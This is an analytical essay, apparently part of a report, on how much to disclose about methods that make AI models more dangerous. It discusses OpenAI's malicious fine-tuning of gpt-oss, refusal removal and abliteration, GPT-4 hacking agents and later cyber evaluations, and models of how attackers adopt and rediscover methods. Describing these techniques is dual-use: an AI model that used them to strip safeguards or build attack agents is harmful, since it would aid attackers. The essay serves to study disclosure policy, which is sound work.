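FAR.AI's toolkit measures what a model can do once its refusals are gone. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers also asked how much more dangerous someone could make them with further training. They trained the larger model, which has 117 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They published the results and an outline of the method, but kept the altered models, much of the data and the training software private.

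Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this "malicious fine-tuning". They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a strong system for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could give gpt-oss a lot of extra training. OpenAI's team simulated this attacker using the internal system that trains the company's reasoning models.

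### Removing refusals, then adding skill

The team first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a difficult science test. Others had already achieved the same results for a few dollars.

The second stage was meant to make the model better at dangerous work. For biology, the team trained it to search the web while it reasoned, using a mixture of public and private data. The public data included several biology tests, so OpenAI was training on evaluation questions, as Shevlane and colleagues had warned attackers might. The private data included questions developed with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific and exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where early versions were furthest behind human experts. Assembling some of this material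 probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to exploit a weakness in a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and a web browser, and the team blocked websites that gave away the answers.

OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research. The team left this out because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and already had extensive training in the relevant skills.

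### Better at biology, little better at hacking

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model already judged below that level. The paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) both include expert scores for the four main biology tests.

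| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point higher |
| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 42% for the median expert | Lower | Lower |
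| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Lower | Lower |

The model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss rather than a late draft, puts o3 ahead on the multiple-choice test too, so a one-point lead is weak evidence.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser. The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give any. The specialist training helped less, and even exercises aimed directly at fixing laboratory errors didn't bring the model to expert level.

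The original model never refused the hacking test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The altered model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

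The team then tried several other ways to improve the hacking scores, including training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

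OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. The margin in biology was narrower than this conclusion suggests. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method, observed that fixing published lab procedures was the only one of four biology tests on which expert baselines had not been exceeded. That test was therefore especially important to the rating. An outside reviewer recommended dropping it because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because the other tests couldn't replace it.

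The second part of the case for release was that similar models were already available. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss generally did best, though often with little or no lead. The team had not given the other three the same training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't advance them significantly. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

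Wallace and colleagues also saw a danger in this reasoning. If every developer shows only that its model is a little better than the last one, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

| Item | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The two stages, the type of training and the tools | The training software |
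| Data | The kinds of task, the names of the public datasets and the number of hacking challenges | OpenAI's own biology data and the examples used to remove refusals |
| Settings | A few general choices | The detailed settings |
| Cost | The budget of the imagined attacker | What OpenAI spent |
| Results | Comparisons with experts, o3 and open models, and the methods that failed | |
| Altered models | | The weights of every version |

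The paper discusses the risk of publication in one short paragraph. The team acknowledged that describing the procedure could inform attackers, but shared only "high-level details" and didn't believe the concern outweighed the benefits of transparency. The paper gives no separate reason for withholding the data, settings or altered models.

OpenAI probably kept the altered models private because the larger gpt-oss runs on a single high-end GPU, so anyone with access to one could have used the altered version immediately. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to protect its training system, which it uses for the models it sells, and might have kept that software private even if it had posed no danger.

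OpenAI named some of the data but left out the cost, so its disclosure doesn't fit neatly on the six-level scale. Even the Frontier Model Forum's compromise would have allowed OpenAI to publish the hours of effort. According to the model card, OpenAI clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources after reviewers asked, but left cost estimates for later.

### Why this outline gives away less

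A description of abliteration is almost enough to carry it out. OpenAI's outline identifies what its method requires, but readers would still have to obtain the specialist data, a great deal of computing power and people who can run a complicated training system themselves.

The published description would probably be most useful to a well-funded team with experience in machine learning but little in biology or security. Individuals and small criminal groups could not carry out the method. A government with its own AI laboratory could, but its researchers would almost certainly know already that training a model on hacking problems might make it better at hacking.

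The argument from scarce resources applies to the second stage, but much of the measured gain in biology came from removing refusals, which is cheap, and from web access, which people can add to a model with ordinary software. An attacker who did both without any specialist training of the model might get a good part of the improvement. The result wouldn't be identical, because OpenAI trained its model to use the browser well, but withholding the expert data probably protected less than its cost would suggest.

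OpenAI had good reason to withhold both the altered gpt-oss weights and the training data. The weights would have been more dangerous at first, but they become less attractive whenever a better open-weight model appears. The data would probably have been more dangerous in the long run, because someone could use a good collection of expert biology questions to train each new model.

The other resources may also become easier to get. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes an open-weight model that customers can fine-tune through the company's own service, without building a training system. The company can refuse a customer or close an account, so the service is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to hide. But a method that only a few laboratories could carry out in 2025 may become feasible for others, and OpenAI can't withdraw the outline if that happens.

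### Telling attackers what works

Even without the data, the paper could save an attacker some wasted effort. It identifies what helped in biology, reports that taking a majority vote among many answers didn't improve the biology scores, and lists several things that barely helped in hacking. An attacker who reads about failed experiments can skip them, and Shevlane and colleagues' test counts such experiments as part of the work.

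However, the most useful pointer was already public. OpenAI had reported that web browsing substantially improved its models' scores on biological risk tests, and researchers had been removing refusals for years. An attacker who believed the hacking results would conclude that an expensive training programme might produce a model slightly worse than o3, and would probably spend the money on something else.

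The limitations section could help an attacker more, because it lists improvements the team hadn't tried. Several of them come from public research, so omitting the list would have made the paper only slightly safer. It would also have made the paper less honest, because readers need the list to judge how close the team got to a true worst case.

This balance depended on the experiments' results. If a small amount of specialist data had lifted gpt-oss well above the experts on every test, attackers would have learned from the same outline that such data was worth buying or stealing. A developer should therefore decide how much to publish after seeing the results. If a model proves much easier to make dangerous than expected, even naming the useful kinds of data may disclose too much, although the developer could still report that the model had failed the test.

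### Checking a partly secret method

OpenAI wanted to release the model it was testing, and a weak attempt to make the model dangerous would have supported the release. Readers therefore need a way to judge how strong the attempt was. They can't repeat OpenAI's measurement the way they can repeat FAR.AI's with its toolkit.

Outside researchers can try their own worst-case fine-tuning, since anyone can download gpt-oss, but few independent groups have the money. If another team produced a much more dangerous model than OpenAI did, it would show that OpenAI had underestimated the worst case. A less dangerous model would prove little, because the team's data or training system might have been inferior.

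OpenAI instead showed an early draft and some unpublished details of the data and methods to METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers could also question the team for an hour, and they made 22 recommendations between them. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data and a new test on laboratory errors. It rejected a suggestion that every test use a technique for choosing among several attempts, because it expected little extra gain.

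METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine of them. After reading the published paper, METR believed that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six it had marked as most urgent. METR's review is useful evidence that the method was reasonable, but it covers less than a full audit would. The first results and transcripts METR received came from o4-mini, a different OpenAI model trained in the same way, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

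SecureBio tested a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. On four sets of biology questions, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual testing, found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3. These results are better evidence than a review of the method alone, because an outside group examined the model that the method produced.

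OpenAI partly met McCaslin and colleagues' requirement for independent review of details kept private, though it chose the reviewers and decided which advice to follow. It could also have published the number of private training examples, the length of the training and the total cost. Readers could then judge how hard the team had tried, and attackers would gain little because none of these figures could be used to train a model in biology.

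The experiment also could not establish a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. The results show what one skilled team managed and are best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker might achieve. In 2026, Wallace and colleagues published the paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with an abstract that no longer mentioned the decision to release gpt-oss. They write there that the results led them to believe the net new harm from releasing it is limited.

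### Less detail about Inkling, a different test for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Since the release of gpt-oss, two other developers have published accounts of how they dealt with dangerous abilities in large open-weight models.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released Inkling on 15 July 2026. Its model card has one clause about removing safeguards, which mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" used to estimate the model's hidden capability. The card doesn't explain how the company suppressed refusals, and gives no training data, settings or scores for dangerous abilities. Readers therefore can't tell whether the method was strong or, like fine-tuning in one of FAR.AI's tests, understated what the model could do.

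Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a post published two weeks later, describes three kinds of testing for Inkling: internal tests, a fine-tuning study intended to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities, and early access for four outside organisations. One of these, FAR.AI, was responsible for testing weapons-related knowledge and hacking. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, much as OpenAI had concluded about gpt-oss. The gpt-oss model card explains far more about how OpenAI reached its conclusion.

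In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters, and said it had reduced the model's hacking skills before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had noticed these skills growing during training. The company traced them to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping ordinary programming tasks.

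Moonshot also described its test, in which the model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to write an attack that runs code of its choice. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 managed 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

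Moonshot disclosed the stages at which it intervened, the kind of material it removed, the design of the test and the effect. Maier notes that the announcement gave no information about the training data or the amount of computing. An attacker could use the announcement to work out what to put back, but would have to find the material and pay to train a very large model. The version with nothing removed scored only 9.5 points higher, so the free model already has most of the ability.

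OpenAI tested what someone could add to gpt-oss, whereas Moonshot compared two versions that it trained itself, so its figures don't show how far an attacker could raise the 81.0% with further training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights had been released. A well-equipped outside team can now try to restore the missing skill and publish what it cost, as Maiwald and colleagues did with filtered protein models. Moonshot could have included that figure in its announcement without revealing the data it removed.

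## Hacking agents: the 2024 study that withheld its prompt

OpenAI's extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking, and the team used only simple scaffolds. A better scaffold can also make a model more dangerous, usually for much less money than training. In April 2024 four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that GPT-4, running inside a short program, could attack real software without human help. They described most of the program's design but withheld the prompt at OpenAI's request.

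### Fifteen known flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested agents on "one-day" flaws, which are public knowledge but which some users haven't yet patched. They collected 15 flaws in open-source software, 14 from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and one from an academic paper. The catalogue rates eight of them high or critical in severity.

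The team set up each flawed program in an isolated environment, gave the agent the public description of the flaw, and let it try five times. A person checked whether the attacks had worked. GPT-4 succeeded at least once on 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%, though only 40% of its individual runs succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models failed every time. Two public vulnerability scanners also found nothing, though they couldn't run on some of the flaws.

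The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so it wasn't just remembering old attacks. In one of its two failures, it couldn't navigate the website's menus. In the other, the detailed description of the flaw was in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its prompt was in English.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws, or 7%. It identified the right flaw in five cases but could turn only one of them into a working attack. It tended to choose one type of attack and keep trying variations when it should have moved on to another.

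A run cost $3.52 on average. At a 40% success rate, that comes to $8.80 for each successful attack. The team estimated that an expert would need half an hour, at a cost of $25. GPT-4 never managed to exploit two of the flaws, so the $8.80 average doesn't apply to them.

### What a reader could copy

| Part of the agent | What Fang and colleagues published | What an imitator had to supply |
|---|---|---|
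| Model | GPT-4, a hosted model | An account with OpenAI |
| Framework | ReAct, a standard public design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting | Nothing |
| Tools | Web browser, command line, web search, file editor and a way to run code | The connections to the model |
| Program | Its length, 91 lines | The code |
| Prompt | Its length, 1,056 tokens, and its general tone | The wording |
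| Flaws | A list of all 15 | The descriptions, nearly all of them in a public catalogue |

This disclosure goes somewhat beyond the general idea and its cost on the six-level scale. The team mentioned the 91 lines of code to show how simple the agent was, and an experienced programmer could have written something similar in a day or so.

Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publication, and the company asked them not to release their prompts publicly. They agreed but offered to share them on request, without saying who would qualify. They also argued that withholding such details was normal practice in machine learning and computer security.

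The prompt was probably about 800 words long. Fang and colleagues disclosed that it was detailed and encouraged the agent to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. News coverage such as ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* reported this to a wider audience. An imitator therefore knew what the prompt was meant to do and lacked only its exact wording and any trial and error behind it.

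### Was the prompt the dangerous part?

The experiments show that the prompt wasn't enough to make an agent dangerous. Weaker models failed in the same kind of agent, and GPT-4 failed on nearly every flaw without its description. But the experiments don't show whether the prompt was necessary, because the team reports no test that gave GPT-4 the same tools and descriptions with a plain, short instruction in place of the prompt.

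Fang and colleagues guessed that the prompt was the main reason their hacking agent seemed to perform much better than one built by a team at Google DeepMind. They couldn't check, because DeepMind hadn't released the details of its agent. DeepMind was also testing its own Gemini models rather than GPT-4, which could explain the gap at least as well. Each team had withheld information that the other would have needed to settle the question.

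Some security specialists doubted the results. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) disagreed with the paper's conclusions and pointed out that the set of flaws was small and mostly of types common in web software. Two months earlier, in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, he had criticised the same group's work on hacking websites and called for careful analysis of any claim about AI-powered hacking.

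The agent could search the web, and Fang and colleagues don't report how often it found attack code that somebody else had already posted. If it often did, GPT-4 was partly reusing other people's work, and the prompt contributed less to its success. Releasing the prompt wouldn't have shown how often this happened. Full transcripts of the runs would have, but they would also have contained working attacks.

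The paper also included advice that may have been more useful to an attacker than the prompt. Fang and colleagues noticed that their agent got stuck on one type of attack, and they suggested adding a planner and helper agents. The group then built such a system. Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* reproduces the abstract of the follow-up paper, which reports that teams of agents could exploit real flaws that nobody had described to them in advance, a task on which the single agent had almost always failed.

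It's odd to withhold 800 words of encouragement and instructions while publishing the change most likely to fix the agent's main weakness, a planner with helpers. But withholding that idea would have achieved little, because it is obvious to anyone who organises work. The prompt was probably a minor hazard. Keeping it private had little downside for the researchers and may have stopped a few people who could assemble a program but not write good instructions for it.

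### Stronger models in a plain scaffold

In June 2026, researchers at Anthropic published an experiment that was close to a successor to Fang's. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave six of the company's models recent security patches and asked them to work out how to attack computers that didn't have those patches. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up anyone else's attack.

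The team was fairly open about its harness, or scaffold. For the Firefox browser, it gave the model a command line, a text editor, the patch, and copies of the software from before and after the fix. The Windows harness was "deliberately minimal", with the same command line and text editor, a test machine, standard software for studying compiled programs, and a few scripts that ran the model's code and reported crashes. Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards.

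The table counts how many flaws each model could use to trigger a crash, which proves that it had found the right bug, and how many it turned into a full attack. For Firefox, a full attack meant running code outside the limits of the browser's JavaScript engine, which the team tested separately from the rest of the browser. For Windows, it meant turning an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

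| Model | Firefox crashes (18 flaws) | Firefox full attacks | Windows crashes (21 flaws) | Windows full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Within each test, every model used the same harness and compute limit, so the differences in results come from the models. The number of Firefox crashes rose from two to 14 with a better model and no new prompting trick. Mythos Preview's eight Windows attacks cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Fang's figure was only $8.80, but the Windows kernel is a much harder target than most of the web software in that earlier study.

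Xiao and colleagues didn't test how much a better harness would have added. A harness seems to matter most when a model can almost do a task, and Opus 4.8 came close to a full Windows attack in several trials but couldn't link the steps. A planner or a longer time limit might have been enough. The team writes that, with enough time and a good enough harness, models have probably been able to produce such attacks for a while.

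Other tests also show large gains from one model to the next. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real systems. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult set.

The speed of this progress suggests roughly how long withholding a good prompt could delay an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of hacking task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute measured length by how long a task takes human experts, and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. If a withheld prompt doubled the length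 of task a model could handle, an attacker without it would catch up in under five months on that trend by waiting for a better model.

This comparison makes the case for publishing look stronger than it is, because an attacker can use a better prompt and a better model together. It also holds only if the attacker can use the new model. A hosted model's safeguards may hinder the attacker, and open-weight models reach the same capability later. However, the AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that the gap between open-weight and leading models on hacking tasks had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in capability.

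All eight open-weight models Fang tested scored zero. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now download, succeeded on most of the tasks in a similar test by its maker, Moonshot. The two tests used different tasks, but an attacker no longer needs OpenAI's permission to use a model that can do this kind of work.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, puts more weight on the scaffold. It argues that "evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk", because the danger increasingly comes from a model combined with its harness, tools and freedom to act. Booz Allen sells cyber security services and so has an interest in the threat looking large, but it is right that a model can't attack a network without tools.

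Attackers can now buy much of what they need. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's commercial coding agent, to attack around thirty organisations. AI agents carried out roughly 80% to 90% of the operation. A product like this already includes the loop and tools that Fang's team had to build in 2024, and its maker keeps improving it. Scaffolds are still useful, but publishing a simple one helps attackers less than it used to because good ones are easy to get.

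### The UK's hardest test network

The UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability with simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on one of these networks that would take people an estimated 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and the institute had planted a route through it.

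By December two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a much harder network. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

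The result shows how much models have improved since Fang's agent, which usually failed unless someone told it where the flaw was. But it isn't evidence that someone with an ordinary account could break into a real company, because nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the kind of network, the purpose of the test and the state of the safeguards, but not the agent's prompt, its tools or the loop that ran them. The introduction to the announcement doesn't describe them either. A longer technical paper accompanies both. Someone who reads only the abstract gets the bare finding, which is the lowest level of disclosure, and some of the test conditions.

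That is enough to produce the first hazard on Shevlane and colleagues' list, proof that something dangerous is possible. Also describing a plain scaffold would probably add very little danger. An attacker with the institute's exact prompt and an ordinary account would still have to get past OpenAI's safeguards, so publishing a jailbreak that reliably defeated them would be much more dangerous than publishing instructions for exploring a network.

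Readers, though, have good reason to want the setup. Someone who knew that GPT-6.2 Astra had won 12 times out of 12, but not that it had a head start, would overrate it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are even harder to interpret without the details, since a better scaffold might have turned some of them into successes. An evaluator could publish the types of tool, the time and token limits, and the number of attempts without releasing the prompt, much as Fang and colleagues did.

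### Waiting for a fix

Fang and colleagues set no date or condition for making their prompt public. Researchers who find a repairable flaw have a more natural way to decide how long to withhold the details, since they can wait until it is fixed.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied attacks that spread from one AI agent to another. In their disclosure note, they say they told the maintainers of all the affected software before publishing. They disclosed the type of vulnerability, their method of analysis, overall results and a defence. They are withholding the software's names and versions, the locations of its vulnerabilities, and the text and scripts used in the attacks "until mitigations are available or an agreed disclosure date is reached".

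Before a fix exists, attackers can use these details, while most users can do little more than switch the software off. Once users install a fix, the attack no longer works on them, and the details help other researchers check the repair and look for similar flaws. A temporary delay therefore avoids publishing when it would do the most harm and the least good. The agreed date also gives maintainers a reason to hurry, since they can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely by leaving it unrepaired. Waiting for a fix doesn't work for released model weights, because developers can't patch the copies people already have.

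Zha and Wang's approach protects best against people who need a finished attack. A skilled reader who knows the type of flaw and the method of analysis could examine popular agent software and may well find the same problems. But leaving out those details would have made the paper nearly useless to developers of other agents, who need to know what to look for in their own products.

It's also hard to say when the delay should end. A fix may be available for weeks before most people install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. In the past, few people had the expertise to work that out. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 such flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview built its first Firefox attack in just under an hour, using a patch that Mozilla had published 18 days before releasing the repaired browser.

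Windows users face a similar delay. According to Xiao and colleagues, Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Researchers who publish their attack on the day of the patch would help attackers who can't afford or access a model like Mythos Preview. Waiting a few weeks still protects users from those attackers, though it no longer does much to stop well-equipped ones. For their Firefox tests, Xiao and colleagues used only flaws whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days.

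Automated attack tools are harder to publish safely because they can keep producing new attacks after developers block the old ones. In *RedCodeAgent*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) announced that the code and data for their tool for testing AI coding assistants were publicly available. The tool keeps a memory of successful attacks and uses it to plan new ones. A team releasing such a tool can publish the program but restrict access to that memory and the successful prompts, so that new users have to find working attacks themselves.

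The restriction gives the makers of the assistants time to block the prompts, after which there is less reason to keep them private. It doesn't stop someone from running the program to build up a new memory, so it is most useful in the first weeks and less useful against someone who can pay for many runs.

Fang's prompt was different because it drew out an ability of GPT-4 rather than a fault in one piece of software that would soon be patched. OpenAI could have trained the model to refuse such work or watched for accounts doing it, and withholding the prompt in the meantime would have made sense, but the paper mentions no such plan. By 2026 much stronger models were doing harder work in a scaffold that Anthropic described in a few paragraphs, so there was little reason left to keep the 2024 prompt private.

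## Are these methods generic and quickly rediscovered?

Qi's team, Arditi's team and Young all defended publication partly by pointing out that attackers could already get much the same thing. People often take this defence further and say that even a method nobody has published yet will soon turn up somewhere else. The full argument makes three claims:

- Standard tools are enough to build the method.
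- Other people will find it soon.
- Publishing it therefore adds little harm.

Publishing a method could still do harm even if its tools are standard and other researchers would soon rediscover it. The harm depends on when attackers start using the method, and they may never learn of another researcher's discovery.

To benefit from a method, attackers first have to hear of it. One commenter in the LessWrong dispute had found the same thing as Lermen's team but decided not to post about it, so that rediscovery didn't help attackers. Attackers also have to trust the method enough to spend time on it. People trade many supposed tricks for getting around safeguards, and a paper that reports success on 13 models shows which one works. Finally, attackers have to be able to use the method, and most people can't until somebody packages it.

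In an earlier paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have got the knowledge anyway and can absorb and apply it. The people who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to use a paper but not to work out the method themselves. A packaged tool also helps people who couldn't have used the paper.

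### Removing refusals by accident

The claim about standard tools is strongest for refusal removal, because people can do it accidentally. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They used versions that left out anything related to safety. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests on subjects ranging from hate speech to financial crime.

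In every case, the fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of the requests than the original. Qi's team had reported the same effect in 2023, but researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and data five times with different random starting points, so their result is unlikely to be a fluke. The size of the effect varied between runs. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on the same data complied with 73% of the requests in one run and 82% in another.

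The team also tested whether the training process itself caused the damage. They trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and its compliance with unsafe requests rose far less. The new material therefore seems to matter more than the process, which is a problem for ordinary developers because they usually fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

An automatic judge counted which replies complied, and it included at least one that was essentially harmless. Both models were also small, so they might not be much use to a criminal. But the experiment needed no harmful examples and no knowledge of how refusals work. Nobody can withhold the method, because developers use it every day for other reasons, and publishing the result at least warns them to test their models again after fine-tuning.

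The same standard method can work on open weights and fail on a hosted model. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, at a cost of $17 to $38 per model, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. They concluded that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service. Fine-tuning on ordinary data had made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe in Qi's tests two years earlier, so OpenAI may have blocked this method since then.

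Evidence that people can carry out a method with standard tools also doesn't show how soon they would have thought of it. Abliteration is simple and inexpensive, but somebody first had to discover the refusal direction. OpenAI's biology training, by contrast, was an obvious idea that required scarce expertise.

### How soon others find the same thing

Shevlane and colleagues proposed asking how hard a method was to invent. The answer also gives a rough forecast of how long rediscovery will take. For fine-tuning on harmful examples, the forecast would have been very soon, and the parallel papers of October 2023 would have confirmed it. Few other elicitation methods have such a clear record of rediscovery.

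Computer security has a longer record of rediscovery, because researchers sometimes report a flaw that someone else has already reported. Even there, research on rediscovery is sparse, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Earlier estimates put the rediscovery rate at 1% to 9%, and a later one was higher. The browser study found that the rate varied widely by type of flaw and was higher for more severe flaws.

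If elicitation methods follow the same pattern as software flaws, the most dangerous ones will tend to stay secret for the shortest time, because more people are looking for them. But the comparison is imperfect, because a software flaw is one specific mistake, while an attacker who wants a model without refusals will accept any method that works. Attackers may therefore find an equivalent method much sooner than anyone rediscovers the original.

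AI models can now do some of this rediscovery. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) took six software flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and gave three other models three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. GPT-5.5's 18 attempts cost about $61, or roughly $12 per successful attempt.

The researchers built each task around a known flaw, so the models probably had much less to search than someone starting from nothing. Six flaws are also too few to give a reliable rediscovery rate. Still, people with access to GPT-5.5 could rediscover half of this small set for the price of a restaurant meal, and stronger models have come out since. Estimates of rediscovery time based on how long people used to take will probably be too long for software flaws, and perhaps for some elicitation methods.

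### The gap between two adoption curves

Imagine a graph of how many attackers are using a method in each month after a team publishes it. A second curve shows how many would have been using it in the same months if the team had kept it private. The effect of publication on attackers is the gap between the two curves, added up over time:

Added use = the sum, over all months, of (users with the paper − users without it)

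The unit is the attacker-month, meaning one attacker using the method for one month. If N attackers would all rediscover the method without the paper, but each would start using it d months later, publication adds N × d attacker-months.

The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose 100 attackers have the skill to use a method from its written description, and all of them start as soon as they hear of it. If someone else publishes an equivalent after one month, the original paper adds 100 × 1 = 100 attacker-months. If an equivalent takes two years, it adds 100 × 24 = 2,400.

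The equivalent might instead appear after one month, but in an obscure place where only 60 of the 100 attackers ever find and trust it. Over five years, the paper would then add 100 attacker-months in the first month and 40 × 59 = 2,360 afterwards, or 2,460 in all. That is slightly more than the 2,400 it would add if all 100 attackers found and trusted an equivalent after two years.

Turning the method into a tool changes the figures more than anything else. Suppose that, in either version, somebody does this 18 months after the method becomes public, and 2,000 more people use the tool.

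| Invented case, over five years | Added use by skilled attackers | Added use through the tool | Total attacker-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent after one month, reaching all 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| Equivalent after one month, reaching only 60 | 2,460 | 2,000 | 4,460 |
| Equivalent after two years, reaching all 100 | 2,400 | 48,000 | 50,400 |
| Equivalent after one month, but too awkward for anyone to package | 100 | 84,000 | 84,100 |

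In the last case, the paper barely helped skilled attackers, who had an equivalent within a month. But their equivalent never led to a tool, so publication gave 2,000 people one in month 18 that they would otherwise have lacked for the remaining 42 months. An evaluator who looked only at skilled attackers would have called publication harmless.

Something like this may have happened with abliteration, since output rose sharply only after someone packaged it as a tool. The invented case overstates the paper's effect if a programmer would otherwise have packaged fine-tuning. If that tool had come out on the same date and worked as well, the paper would have added nothing through packaging.

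A fix also reduces how much attackers gain from publication. If the company behind a hosted model blocks the method after two months, 100 attackers gain at most 200 attacker-months, even if an equivalent method would have taken two years to appear. Developers can't impose such a cutoff on open weights already in circulation.

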